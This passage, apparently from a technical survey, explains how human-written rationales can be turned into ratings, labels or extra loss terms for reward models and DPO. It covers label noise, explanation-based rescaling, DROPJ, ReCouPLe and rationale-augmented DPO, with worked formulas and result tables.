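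Which labels were wrong also mattered. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. Wu considers this especially worrying because choice blindness is most likely in close calls. The evidence for this comes from the language-model judges, which accepted false attributions more readily when their first preference was weak. Wu did not report the same comparison for people.

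Developers may not notice the problem from the reward model's own scores. Wu used the models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with a model trained on the original labels. When half the labels were flipped, the picks were no better than random, yet the corrupted model's scores for its picks kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Its scores still partly reflected length, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between score and number of characters.

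Choice blindness would not itself cause errors like these, because an ordinary platform records the rater's choice before asking for the reason, and nobody then replaces that choice. Wu flipped the labels for the experiment. The results apply to raters whose choices are unstable for other reasons, such as those Ghafouri and colleagues found giving different scores to identical exchanges.

### Different reasons behind the same label

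Two raters can truthfully give different reasons for the same choice, as in the earlier example of the drug's side effects. The most detailed evidence on this comes from natural language inference rather than preference labeling. In that task, annotators read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a trained annotator sort more than 3,000 written explanations from two such datasets into eight kinds of reasoning, including pointing out that the text doesn't mention something and drawing on knowledge of the world. In one dataset, VariErr, four people labelled every item. When all four chose the same label, 76% of the pairs of explanations fell into the same category. The figure was 62% for four frequent annotators in the other dataset, LiveNLI.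 So even with unanimous labels, 24% of the pairs in VariErr and 38% in LiveNLI used different kinds of reasoning.

Annotators who gave the same kind of reason usually chose the same label. Those who chose the same label were less likely to give the same kind of reason. One of the exceptions was an item in which annotators read that an author had begun with hunches about what can go wrong in agency management, and judged whether it followed that the hunches were unrealistic. One annotator answered "neutral" because the text does not say whether they were realistic. Another answered "contradiction", noting that the text had not called them unrealistic. That explanation supports "neutral" better than "contradiction", and a program that tried to recover the label from the explanation might well get it wrong.

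Some of the differences are personal habits. On largely the same LiveNLI items, one annotator appealed to inferences from world knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested whether a program could recognise annotators from such habits. They used VariErr again and a dataset in which four people scored how closely two sentences paraphrase each other. Neither dataset concerns preferences. The two papers also share several authors and the VariErr data, so their findings are not fully independent.

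A single explanation mostly reflects the sentences it is about. Chen and colleagues therefore converted each label and explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and removed the part it shared with the sentences. On VariErr, a classifier given one explanation could then identify which of four annotators wrote it 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the lists for 50 explanations by the same annotator were averaged, the classifier was right 96.4% of the time. The pattern was stronger in the paraphrase data.

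The classifier's input included the labels as well as the explanations, so it may have relied partly on some annotators' tendency to choose "neutral". But annotators also differed in how long their explanations were and how often they used the first person or words like "might". Chen and colleagues show that people explain themselves in a stable way, but not that they report their real grounds, since a person could write "more accurate" for years out of habit. If raters of AI outputs have similar habits, a model trained on their rationales could pick up the phrasing of whoever wrote the most.

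The reading study by de Langis and colleagues is the one that concerns preferences, but its raters picked their reasons from a list of five instead of writing them. The team tested whether raters who shared a reason also agreed more often on the choice, and found a weak association that just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). The statistic has four degrees of freedom, which fits a comparison of agreement rates across the five reasons better than a comparison of pairs who shared a reason with pairs who did not. The p-value is also what this statistic gives without correction for the number of tests the team ran. With only five broad options, raters could easily pick the same reason and mean different things by it, so the result is weak evidence in either direction.

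The mouse recordings suggest that raters who agree often attend to different parts of the text. The words each rater dwelt on overlapped by only 16% for pairs who agreed, compared with 13% for pairs who disagreed. Raters also skipped an average of 21.7 words in the rejected response and 15.6 in the chosen one, and the skipped words clustered towards the end. A rater who writes that an answer "doesn't mention the risks" may therefore not have read the paragraph that does. Researchers could check whether raters had read the passages their stated reasons depend on by combining mouse recordings with free-text rationales.

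## Turning a written reason into a rating or label before training

The most direct way to use a written reason is to turn it into a finer rating or a changed preference label before training. This requires no change to the reward model. But if the reason is misread, the wrong rating or label enters the training data, where it looks just like the rater's own judgement.

### From four ratings to a hundred-point scale

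In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023), Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues call their version explanation-based rescaling. Their raters judged answers to questions about news articles, such as why inflation was expected to stay high. Three OpenAI models, from an early GPT-3 to GPT-4, wrote most of the answers, and people wrote some.

Eight workers on Mechanical Turk, chosen after four qualification rounds, supplied about 12,600 judgements, five for each answer. For each judgement, the worker rated how complete the answer was ("complete", "missing minor", "missing major" or "missing all"), listed the article sentences the answer should have used, and explained the rating in free text.

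GPT-4 then turned each judgement into a score from 0 to 100. Its prompt contained the article, the rating, the explanation and the list of missing sentences, but not the answer itself. It also contained a rubric:

| State of the answer | Points deducted from 100 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0 |
| Lacks one or more minor details | 5 to 30 |
| Lacks a major part | At least 40, and more than 50 if it gives less than half of the correct information |
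| Only marginally relevant information | 70 |
| Nothing correct, although the article has the information | 100 |

The rubric was written after the raters had finished, using 20 of their judgements as a guide, so it could draw distinctions that the four ratings didn't offer. It fixed "complete" at 100 and "missing all" at 0, because explanations of those ratings rarely added anything. Raters had chosen one of these two ratings 85% of the time, so the conversion affected only the other 15% of judgements.

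### Same rating, different scores

Five workers judged an answer to the inflation question, and four of them rated it "missing major". GPT-4 gave their judgements three different scores. Three experts also scored them with the same rubric, and the last column shows the experts' average.

| The rater's complaint | GPT-4 | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Partly correct, but misses the factors in four sentences of the article | 40 | 35 |
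| First sentence is wrong, and the rest misses the factors in those four sentences | 30 | 27 |
| Two sentences are irrelevant, and the rest is accurate but misses several causes | 40 | 30 |
| Partly correct, but misses the domestic factors in five sentences | 50 | 23 |

The first two raters noticed the same gaps, but the second also found an error. GPT-4 scored the second judgement 10 points lower than the first, and the experts scored it 8 points lower, which is what the method is meant to achieve. The last complaint is almost the same as the first, but GPT-4 scored it 10 points higher than the first and the experts scored it 12 points lower.

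Suppose these explanations were about different answers, and a developer made preference labels by comparing GPT-4's scores. The ratings alone would produce ties. Comparing the scores for the first two explanations would produce a label that the experts' scores support, but comparing the first and last would produce one that the experts' scores contradict. GPT-4's average error on "missing major" judgements was 14 points, so a 10-point gap is a poor basis for a label.

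Turning ratings into rankings can produce many ties. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that 57.4% of pairs in its data tied this way. Raters probably do prefer one output in some of these pairs. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that raters consistently preferred one output in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. But they learned this by asking raters to compare the two outputs directly, which requires no written reason.

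### How close the scores came

The experts scored 145 judgements, 105 of them with the two middle ratings. The table shows how many points each method was from the experts' average.

| Method | Missing minor | Missing major | All four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values, 70 for minor and 30 for major | 15.1 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4's average score for each rating | 8.7 | 14.1 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4's score for each explanation | 7.9 | 14.4 | 8.1 |
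| The same, without the rubric | 15.6 | 19.8 | 12.9 |

Explanation-based rescaling reduced the overall error from 10.1 to 8.1 points, but slightly increased it for "missing major". Most of the gain came from assigning a better value to each rating. Giving every "missing minor" judgement the average score of about 79, and every "missing major" judgement about 51, reduced the error to 8.4. Such a change affects a reward model that learns to predict the numbers, but not one that learns only which output scored higher, because the order of the ratings stays the same.

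The sample also has a much higher share of the two middle ratings than the full dataset. If those ratings appeared at their usual frequency and the extreme ratings had no error, the average error would fall from about 2.2 points to 1.4.

Wadhwa and colleagues used Kendall's tau to test whether GPT-4 could rank judgements that shared a rating. Tau is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Between GPT-4's ranking and the experts' average, tau was 0.45 for "missing minor" and 0.20 for "missing major". Between pairs of experts, it was 0.51 to 0.62 for "missing minor" and 0.16 to 0.25 for "missing major". GPT-4 was therefore slightly below the experts' range for "missing minor" and within it for "missing major".

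However, counting the sentences that a worker had listed as missing did at least as well at ranking, at 0.49 and 0.35. With only about 50 judgements per rating, the differences may be due to chance. GPT-4's input also included the list, so the comparison doesn't show that the free text improved the ranking. The count was much worse at setting the level of the scores, with an overall error of 24.2 points.

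A separate expert checked 630 explanations and found 87% plausible, ranging from 74% to 94% by worker. Some rejected explanations gave the correct answer instead of criticising the answer shown, and others made claims about contested political topics that the article did not support. The expert did not see the ratings, so the check shows only that most explanations were sensible comments on the answers, not that they matched the ratings or gave the workers' real reasons.

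### Strict raters and the converter's own opinion

The main argument for converting written reasons into ratings or labels is that raters use the same scale differently. One worker rated 69% of one model's answers complete, while two others rated 43% and 48% complete. Two workers may also notice the same omission but disagree about whether it is minor or major. If both describe it, a common rubric could in principle assign the same score to both descriptions.

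This method can correct very little of that difference. A lenient worker's "complete" stays at 100 whatever the explanation contains. The rubric puts minor omissions between 70 and 95 and major ones at 60 or below. If GPT-4 follows the workers' ratings, two workers who describe the same omission will still be at least 10 points apart when one rates it minor and the other major. GPT-4's scores generally stayed in the order of the ratings.

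Average agreement between workers, again measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.33 before the conversion and 0.32 after it. Wadhwa and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted a finer scale that preserved real disagreement. These figures don't show that the conversion corrected for strictness, but they aren't strong evidence against it either, because Kendall's tau compares only rankings. A worker who is equally strict about everything can rank the answers the same way a lenient one does. A better measure would be whether the gap between strict and lenient workers' average scores for the same answers narrowed.

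Critics can also object that the converting model adds its own preferences. Withholding the answer from GPT-4 was a sensible precaution because it kept GPT-4 from grading the answer itself. The version without a rubric did worse, and its scores for one rating often overlapped with those for another. That version's prompt also included the question and the answer, so both the missing rubric and GPT-4's own opinion of the answer may have contributed to the errors.

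*A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) asks a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, first without people's explanations and then with them. A developer could do the same with a model that converts written reasons into ratings or labels, first showing it the outputs without the rater's reason. Any preference it shows then comes from the model itself, so the developer could separate that preference from the effect of the reason.

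It is still unclear whether fluent or emphatic wording changes the score an explanation receives. GPT-4 gave 85 both to a vague remark that an answer "misses some relevant info" and to a precise complaint about a missing street name. A more forceful description of the same gap might have lowered the score. Wadhwa and colleagues ran the conversion four times and got nearly the same error each time (7.97 to 8.18), but the wording of the explanations never changed. Rewording them without changing their content would test this directly. The experts' scores can't settle the question because the experts read the same explanations and may also have reacted to their tone.

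Wadhwa and colleagues suggest using their method for RLHF, but they did not train a reward model on the scores. Their results show how using written reasons changes ratings, but not how much it would change a learned reward.

### A safety reason inside the label

DROPJ, a method for training agents, does include that last step, and it avoids the problem of writing style by not using prose. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, tested it on a racing game in which a car should cover as much track as possible without driving on the grass. They trained a simulator on recorded drives, had a person drive in it, and cut that person's drives into short clips.

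A labeller then compared pairs of clips, first judging whether each clip was safe and choosing the better one only if both were. These answers determined the label μ, which is the target for the model's predicted probability that the first clip is preferred.

| Labeller's answers | μ |
|---|---|
| Only the first clip is safe | 1 |
| Both are safe, and the first is better | 0.75 |
| Both are safe and equally good, or both are unsafe | 0.5 |
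| Both are safe, and the second is better | 0.25 |
| Only the second clip is safe | 0 |

The reward model trains on these labels with a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that allows values between 0 and 1:

`loss = -[ μ * log(p) + (1 - μ) * log(1 - p) ]`

Here p is the sigmoid of the difference between the two clips' total rewards. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when p equals the label μ. With a label of 0.75, this happens at a difference of log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10, while with a label of 1 the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. If the model starts by scoring both clips equally, the gradient with respect to the difference has size 0.25 for a label of 0.75 and 0.5 for a label of 1.

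With preferences alone, both labels would be 1. The safety reason therefore weakens the other labels and leaves the safety labels at the maximum. The paper states as a theorem that the resulting model puts safety first. The proof relies on the larger gradient, which explains why safety labels have more influence near the start of training but doesn't guarantee how the car will drive.

Real people gave the feedback, because the researchers could not use the game's built-in reward to simulate answers about clips from the learned simulator. One main labeller answered the questions, and the best model for each method used 500 comparisons. Even without the safety questions, the labelling rules favoured a clip in which the car stayed on the road, so the methods differed mainly in the strength of their labels.

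Over ten test drives, the DROPJ car spent less time on the grass than a car trained on preferences alone (p = 0.0036) and a car trained on preferences with an "equal" option (p = 0.0215). It earned a lower return than the latter (p = 0.0058), partly because it slowed down for turns. Each comparison took less than a second longer on average. These tests used the best trained model for each method, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the models were retrained.

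A second labeller answered the same questions. Excluding skipped comparisons, the two labellers disagreed on about 2% of comparisons with an unsafe clip and 23% of those in which both clips were safe. Training on the second labeller's answers produced a car that stayed off the grass and earned a similar return. Labels based on reasons may work well here because people agree on whether a car has touched the grass. They agree much less on which of two safe drives is better, and reasons for preferring one chatbot answer to another are often closer to that kind of judgment.

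The method depends heavily on the reasons being correct. When Kazantzidis and colleagues randomly changed 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the return fell somewhat but the car still rarely drove on the grass. But the safety benefit collapsed when they corrupted more than 15% of the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip.

In a harder version of the game with potholes and other cars, the labeller chose the most serious problem from a menu, and the developers set a weight for each one. When only potholes were added, a weight of 1 for grass and 0.95 for potholes produced a car that almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Swapping the weights had the opposite effect. The reward therefore depends on the developers' priorities as well as the labeller's reasons, though the weights are visible and easy to change.

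When other cars were also added, reducing the weight of ordinary preferences to 0.75 no longer gave a clear benefit. The car had fewer collisions but hit more potholes and spent more time on the grass. The labeller had also marked down clips in which the car was heading towards an obstacle but had not yet hit it. The menu had no option for this, so these choices were counted as ordinary preferences and given less weight, even though they were partly about safety.

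### Discarding labels because of their reasons

A developer can also use a rationale to decide how much a label should count. Ghafouri and colleagues propose multiplying each example's loss by a weight w, so that less reliable labels have less influence:

`total loss = w1 * loss1 + w2 * loss2 + ...`

A weight of 0 removes the example. The weights come from how consistently raters answer, but the same formula would work with weights based on their written reasons.

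*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used raters' written reasons to filter the raters for its Community Alignment dataset. It asked for a written justification for 28% of the choices in the main phase of collection, and people audited the text. Raters were removed if they repeatedly wrote poor justifications, copied and pasted them, or seemed to be using AI tools. Together with attention tests and other checks, the audit removed more than 350 people.

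Removing raters whose written justifications an auditor considers poor should catch people who don't read the outputs, but it could also exclude careful raters who write badly. That would matter especially in a dataset meant to record differences in values, if people with some views or backgrounds are more likely to write justifications the auditor considers good. Comparing the choices of the removed and remaining raters would show whether the filter had shifted the labels.

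McDonnell and colleagues tried filtering by similarity with excerpts from web pages. Applied to preferences, this method could discard the one rater who noticed an error that everyone else missed.

In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels on 500 items, then judged whether each explanation was valid for its label. According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), this second round took place two months later and was blinded. With this check, a developer can keep a minority label if its reason is judged valid, but has to pay for another round of work.

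*RationalRewards* (2026) automates a narrower check on model-written reasons for preferring one image over another. It keeps a reason only if a model can identify the preferred image from the reason without seeing the label. The same check could catch human-written reasons that contradict the recorded choice, but it might also discard honest choices that raters explained poorly.

HelpSteer2-Preference used none of these methods, although it had a written reason for nearly every choice. Wang and colleagues filtered the pairs using only the choices. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which the raters' scores were too far apart, and a further 22% had an average score that rounded to zero. Agreement between raters, measured by a weighted kappa, rose from 0.489 to 0.878, but removing disagreements would raise agreement even if the discarded choices were right.

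Scores of −1, −1 and 1, where negative numbers favour the first output, average to roughly zero, so a pair with those scores was dropped. Reading the raters' reasons might have given the pair a usable label. If the third rater had misread the prompt, the first output should win, but if that rater had found a factual error in the first output that the others missed, the second should win. Rationales could add the most information in close cases like this, but the label would then depend largely on the judgement of the person or model reading them.

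## Training a scalar reward with reasons as an extra signal

Developers can also leave every label unchanged and use the written reasons in the loss. The same choice then changes the reward model's weights differently depending on the reason the rater gave.

### What the choice alone leaves open

In the robot-arm example from Hwang and colleagues, a large red box is always preferred to a small blue one. More comparisons of the same kind don't show which feature matters, because either size or colour could explain every one of them. A reward model may still base its scores on colour.

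Causal confusion occurs when a reward model bases its scores on a feature that merely accompanies what people want. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) cites a study by Tien and colleagues in which reward models became confused in this way even after learning from thousands of preferences. Spurious features or a larger model could cause the confusion.

Reward models for chatbots have the same problem. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) lists causal misidentification among their persistent difficulties. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes separating attributes that should not affect the reward, such as length and sycophancy, from the rest of what the model has encoded about an answer. A rater's reason could show a model which attributes to separate.

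### Reasons about a fixed list of features

Two methods from 2024 used reasons in this way, but both needed developers to list the relevant features in advance. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, describe each option as a list of numbers, one per feature, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum. In their main example, a person compares two mushrooms, then says which of the two has the better colour, the better shape and so on. The loss combines both kinds of answer:

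`loss = (1 - β) * loss on whole choices + β * loss on feature choices`

Both parts are Bradley-Terry losses, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the feature answers count.

Peng and colleagues also ask people which features mattered, and they treat any feature a person leaves out as irrelevant. They then create new comparisons by swapping the unmentioned features between the two options and keeping the label. If someone prefers a large red box to a small blue one and mentions only size, the method adds a comparison in which a large blue box beats a small red one. This is the case that was missing from the data. With k unmentioned features there are 2^k − 1 swaps, so leaving out five features produces 31 extra labels.

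In tests on choosing mushrooms and flights, combining raters' overall choices with their reasons worked better than using either alone. A user study found no significant increase in labelling effort. The method's weakness is how it treats features the rater doesn't mention. If colour also influenced the rater but size was easier to mention, some of the added labels may be the opposite of what the rater would have chosen.

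Holk and colleagues let people write freely and used a language model to match the text to the list. Their robot had to move through a corridor with people in it, and the features were distance to the goal, distance to people and speed. One user explained that the preferred robot kept further from people and walls and moved more slowly. From this the language model produced two entries, "distance to human: positive, high" and "speed: positive, low". A program then searched the preferred clip for the stretch where the robot was furthest from people and the stretch where it was slowest, and training raised the reward there:

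`loss = preference loss - a * (reward in praised stretches) + b * (reward in criticised stretches)`

The paper's printed equations have these two signs reversed, which contradicts its description unless the weights a and b are negative.

This loss can lower the reward for part of a preferred clip, which a preference label on the whole clip can't do directly. In one of the paper's examples, a person prefers a route but complains that the robot came needlessly close to a group of people.

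A program has to be able to measure every feature on the list, which is easy for a robot's distance from a wall but hard for the warmth of a letter's tone.

### How ReCouPLe splits the score

ReCouPLe, which Hwang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, does not use the list. It treats the reason as a direction in the space where the model represents trajectories.

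1. A language model called T5 converts the task description and the reason into two vectors, θ and ψ. Training never changes T5.
2. A trainable encoder converts each trajectory into a vector φ of the same length, by adding up vectors for its individual steps. The trajectory's score is the inner product r = φ · θ.
3. The method splits φ into a part that lies along ψ and a remainder at right angles to it.
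4. The loss fits the preference using only the part along the reason, and penalises differences in the remainder.

The split is an ordinary projection:

`φ_along = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) * ψ`

`φ_rest = φ - φ_along`

Taking the inner product of each part with θ gives two partial scores, r_along and r_rest, which add up to r.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the first currently tracks size while the second tracks redness. Trajectory A, with the large red box, has φ = (2, 3), and trajectory B, with the small blue box, has φ = (1, 0). The rater's reason is size, so ψ = (1, 0). The task vector is θ = (0.6, 0.8).

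| Part of the score | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the reason | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Remainder | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Total | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

The plain Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the total difference of 3.0. That difference gives a 95% probability that the rater prefers A, so the loss is only 0.05 and training has almost nothing left to correct. But the reason supports just 0.6 of the 3.0. If the colours were swapped, the large blue box would have the vector (2, 0) and score 1.2, while the small red one would have (1, 3) and score 3.0, so the model would pick the wrong box.

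Hwang and colleagues propose two losses that prevent this. Write d_along for the difference in the part along the reason (0.6 here) and d_rest for the difference in the remainder (2.4). The stricter version, ReCouPLe-EC, has an equality constraint that pushes the two remainders to be the same:

`loss = -log sigmoid(d_along) + λ * d_rest²`

The first term is 0.44 and the squared difference is 5.76, so a pair that looked settled under the plain loss now has a large one. The looser version, ReCouPLe-IC, has an inequality constraint. It only asks that the reason explain more of the preference than the remainder does:

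`loss = -log sigmoid(d_along) + λ * [ -log sigmoid(d_along - d_rest) - log sigmoid(d_along + d_rest) ]`

In the example, the two terms in brackets are 1.95 and 0.05. The second term is the plain Bradley-Terry loss on the total score. Without it, the model could keep lowering the loss by making the remainder count against the preferred trajectory.

Both versions add another term when the part of a trajectory's score along the reason's direction exceeds a set fraction of the total. This keeps the reward from depending entirely on that direction. The rest of the score can then reflect what both trajectories share, such as whether the task is to push or to lift.

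Only the encoder changes during training. It might learn to represent A as (3, 1) and B as (0, 1), which makes d_along 1.8 and d_rest zero. If a model trained on labels alone had stopped at a total difference of 3.0, the leak on this pair would be 1.8 − 3.0, or −1.2. Training with the text would then have made the model less confident about this pair without changing which trajectory scores higher. The benefit would come on other pairs, where size and colour favour different trajectories.

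Scoring a new trajectory requires φ and θ but not ψ, so the task description is the only text input to the finished model. Developers can delete the reasons once training ends.

### Swapping the colours

Hwang and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm and two cubes that differed in size and colour. The arm had to handle the larger cube. During training, that cube was always red in two tasks (Pick and Pull) and always blue in two others (Place and Push). For the test, they swapped the colours.

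A program generated all the labels and reasons, without human participants. It paired trajectories that handled the larger cube with trajectories that handled the smaller one, always labeled the former as preferred, and gave every pair the same correct reason, "the cube is larger".

The table shows how often each model scored the preferred trajectory higher after the swap, averaged over three training runs. The "simple reason loss", adapted from Peng and colleagues' method, adds a second Bradley-Terry loss on φ · ψ but doesn't penalise the remainder.

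| Task | Labels only | Simple reason loss | ReCouPLe-EC | ReCouPLe-IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, trained on two tasks | 0.600 | 0.620 | 0.820 | 0.633 |
| Place, trained on two tasks | 0.820 | 0.800 | 0.940 | 0.807 |
| Pick, trained on four tasks | 0.707 | 0.700 | 0.773 | 0.600 |
| Push, trained on four tasks | 1.000 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Place, trained on four tasks | 0.840 | 0.807 | 0.880 | 0.807 |
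| Pull, trained on four tasks | 0.907 | 0.913 | 0.860 | 0.867 |

With two training tasks, ReCouPLe-EC was right on 82% of Pick comparisons, compared with 60% for labels alone. The simple reason loss barely helped. A model rewarded only for agreeing with the reason can still use colour as well, and the penalty on the remainder appears to prevent this. When Hwang and colleagues removed that penalty from ReCouPLe, its average accuracy on the two tasks fell from 0.872 to 0.726, close to the 0.710 for labels alone.

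The advantage nearly disappears with four tasks. ReCouPLe-EC did worse than labels alone on Pull, and its average over the four tasks was 0.878, against 0.864 for labels alone. ReCouPLe-IC averaged 0.819, worse than labels alone. The advantage probably shrinks because the labels from four tasks already include many examples of larger cubes in both colours, which leaves less confusion for reasons to correct.

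The results above come from models that received each cube's size, colour and position as numbers. The gains from reasons were much larger when the models received camera images instead. With four tasks, average accuracy after the colour swap was 0.705 with labels alone, 0.889 with the simple reason loss and 0.985 with ReCouPLe-EC. With two tasks, the model trained on labels alone got only 17% of Pick comparisons right, which means it had learned to follow colour almost entirely, while ReCouPLe-EC got 71% right. Reasons seem to help most when the spurious feature is easier to learn than the real one, as colour is in an image.

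### Does the meaning of the words matter?

The reason enters training as a fixed vector, and the encoder starts with no link between this vector and size. If Pick were the only task, the encoder could represent redness along the direction of "the cube is larger" and satisfy the loss perfectly. This is difficult because the same reason also accompanies Place, where the larger cube is blue. Hwang and colleagues credit the contrast between tasks with opposite colours.

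A meaningless phrase attached to every pair might therefore have worked just as well, since it would also have indicated that one shared feature explains all the choices. The paper reports no such control. The task descriptions also already mentioned the "larger cube", so the labels-only model had received the sentence's information in another form. In this experiment, the benefit came more from how the loss used the sentence than from any new information in it.

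ReCouPLe-EC evidently doesn't depend on the exact wording of a reason. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the single reason with 16 paraphrases per task, including "cube is bigger", "red cube is larger" and "smaller cube is not picked", accuracy rose from 0.820 to 0.867 on Pick and from 0.940 to 0.967 on Place, even though some paraphrases named the spurious colour. But T5 probably gives these phrases similar vectors, so they could still have worked as a common tag.

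Developers may not need a reason for every comparison. When Hwang and colleagues kept the reasons for only 25% of pairs and used the plain loss on the rest, ReCouPLe-EC scored 0.783 on Pick. It scored 0.767 with reasons for 50% of pairs, so differences of a few points are within the noise. They compare these results with the 0.540 accuracy of a model trained only on labels from Pick, but the fairer comparison is with the model trained on both tasks, which scored 0.600.

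Adding reasons also helped more than adding labels. ReCouPLe-EC reached 0.733 on Pick with 200 comparisons per task, while labels alone reached 0.693 with 2,000.

### When there is more than one reason

A second set of simulated tasks, from a benchmark called Meta-World, came closer to the variety of real rationales. Its built-in reward is a sum of parts, such as gripping firmly or moving the puck towards the goal. For each pair, a program calculated how much better the preferred trajectory did on each part, and drew one part at random as the reason:

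`P(reason j) = exp(advantage_j) / sum of exp(advantage) over all parts`

If the advantages on three parts were 2, 1 and 0, the program would cite each as the reason with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, respectively. Hwang and colleagues chose this rule because people usually name the main factor but sometimes name a lesser one. The rule also makes the simulated rater sometimes cite a part on which the preferred trajectory was no better.

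The reward model was trained on three tasks and tested on an unseen fourth, Pick-Place. Accuracy on Pick-Place was 0.547 with labels alone, 0.553 with the simple reason loss, 0.663 with ReCouPLe-EC and 0.627 with ReCouPLe-IC. But on Push-Wall, one of the training tasks, accuracy fell from 0.893 to 0.843 with ReCouPLe-EC and 0.823 with ReCouPLe-IC.

In another test, floor colour was the spurious feature. Preferred trajectories had a blue floor and the others a grey one for Push, and the colours were reversed for Push-Wall. After the colours were swapped, a model trained on labels alone scored 0.367 on Push and 0.227 on Push-Wall. ReCouPLe-IC scored 0.793 and 0.900, better than ReCouPLe-EC's 0.713 and 0.760. The equality constraint in ReCouPLe-EC suits data in which one reason fully explains each preference. When trajectories differ in several ways that matter, it penalises differences that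 the model ought to reward.

That limitation would matter for chatbot answers. In the earlier example of the drug's side effects, ReCouPLe-EC would reward output A along the direction of the first rater's reason, which was A's caution. It would try to cancel every other difference between the outputs, including A's longer list of effects, though that list may well have mattered too. T5 would turn the second rater's whole sentence into one vector, mixing a complaint about the warning with a compliment for the list.

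Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that ReCouPLe assumes reliable reasons and that real ones may be noisy. They did not test it on human reasons or on deliberately wrong ones. DROPJ, which puts safety reasons into the labels, was at least tested with corrupted answers. People can give sincere reasons that had little to do with their choice, as Wu showed by swapping chatbot responses, and ReCouPLe would treat such a reason as the only permitted explanation of the label.

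### The reward inside a language model

Many language model developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference labels, and the reward is implicit in the model's probabilities.

The idea starts from the usual aim of RLHF, which is a model π that earns a high reward without moving far from a reference model π_ref. A constant β sets the cost of moving away. The best possible model under these terms gives each output a probability proportional to

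`π_ref(y | x) * exp( r(x, y) / β )`

Solving this for the reward gives

`r(x, y) = β * log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt x`

The last term is the same for both outputs in a comparison, so it cancels from the difference between their rewards. The remaining term, the implicit reward, is β times the log of the ratio between the output's probability under the model being trained and its probability under the reference model. DPO uses the implicit reward in the Bradley-Terry loss.

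Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen output by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 3. Their implicit rewards are then 0.5 and −0.3. The difference of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.37, as it would in a separate scalar reward model. Any training that changes the probability of an output also changes its implicit reward.

### Learning to predict the reason

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, make use of this link. They add a term that trains the language model to write the rationale when given the prompt, the two outputs and the label:

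`loss = -log sigmoid( r(x, y_chosen) - r(x, y_rejected) ) - γ * log π( rationale | x, y_chosen preferred to y_rejected )`

Here r is the implicit reward. The formula comes from the chain rule of probability, by which the joint probability of a label and a rationale is the probability of the label times the probability of the rationale given the label. This derivation gives γ = 1, but the main experiments used γ = 2. Both terms train the same weights, so the rationale text can affect the reward. The finished model answers prompts without any rationale.

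As printed, the formula gives the rationale far more influence than the label. At the start of training, the model equals the reference model, so the preference term is log 2, or about 0.69. A rationale of 60 tokens, each with a probability of one half, would add 2 × 60 × log 2, or about 83. If the training code averages over tokens, the rationale term would be much smaller. Results changed little when Just and colleagues varied γ from 1 to 10.

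A language model with between three and eight billion parameters wrote the rationales. It read each pair together with its label and explained why the preferred output was better. In most experiments this was Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same model that was later trained. With this method, the label is the only information from the rater that enters the reward.

Some of these explanations were also wrong. One pair of answers responded to a question about which organs secrete hormones. According to one rationale, the preferred answer was better because it simply named the kidneys, while the other gave too much detail. According to a second rationale, which the model wrote for the same pair when asked to be specific, the preferred answer was better because it was detailed, while the other merely mentioned the kidneys. Both rationales support the label, but at least one misdescribes the answers.

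### Better answers, or shorter ones?

Even so, the rationales improved the results. Just and colleagues trained on up to 12,000 pairs from each of two public datasets, Orca DPO Pairs and UltraFeedback, and had GPT-4o compare the models' answers on 512 test prompts. On Orca, the model trained with ordinary DPO levelled off after 9,000 pairs, beating the starting model about 60% of the time. The model trained with rationales reached that win rate after 3,000 pairs and eventually passed 66%.

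The size of the advantage is less clear in direct comparisons with ordinary DPO on Orca. Two Mistral models trained with rationales won 55% to 66% of comparisons across different values of γ, while an experiment with more rounds of training gave win rates of 71% to 76%. For a third model, Zephyr-7B-Beta, general rationales brought an advantage (55% to 58%) but detailed ones did not (48% to 51%).

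The most striking change was in length.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO with rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Average output length, trained on Orca | 2,021 | 364 |
| Average output length, trained on UltraFeedback | 2,066 | 1,299 |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA, trained on Orca | 34.9% | 35.7% |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA, trained on UltraFeedback | 31.5% | 33.1% |

Just and colleagues observe that answers become much shorter when the rationales mention conciseness. This looks like a clear effect of the text, because training on the labels alone would favor longer answers. In UltraFeedback, the preferred answers average 1,305 characters and the rejected ones 1,124.

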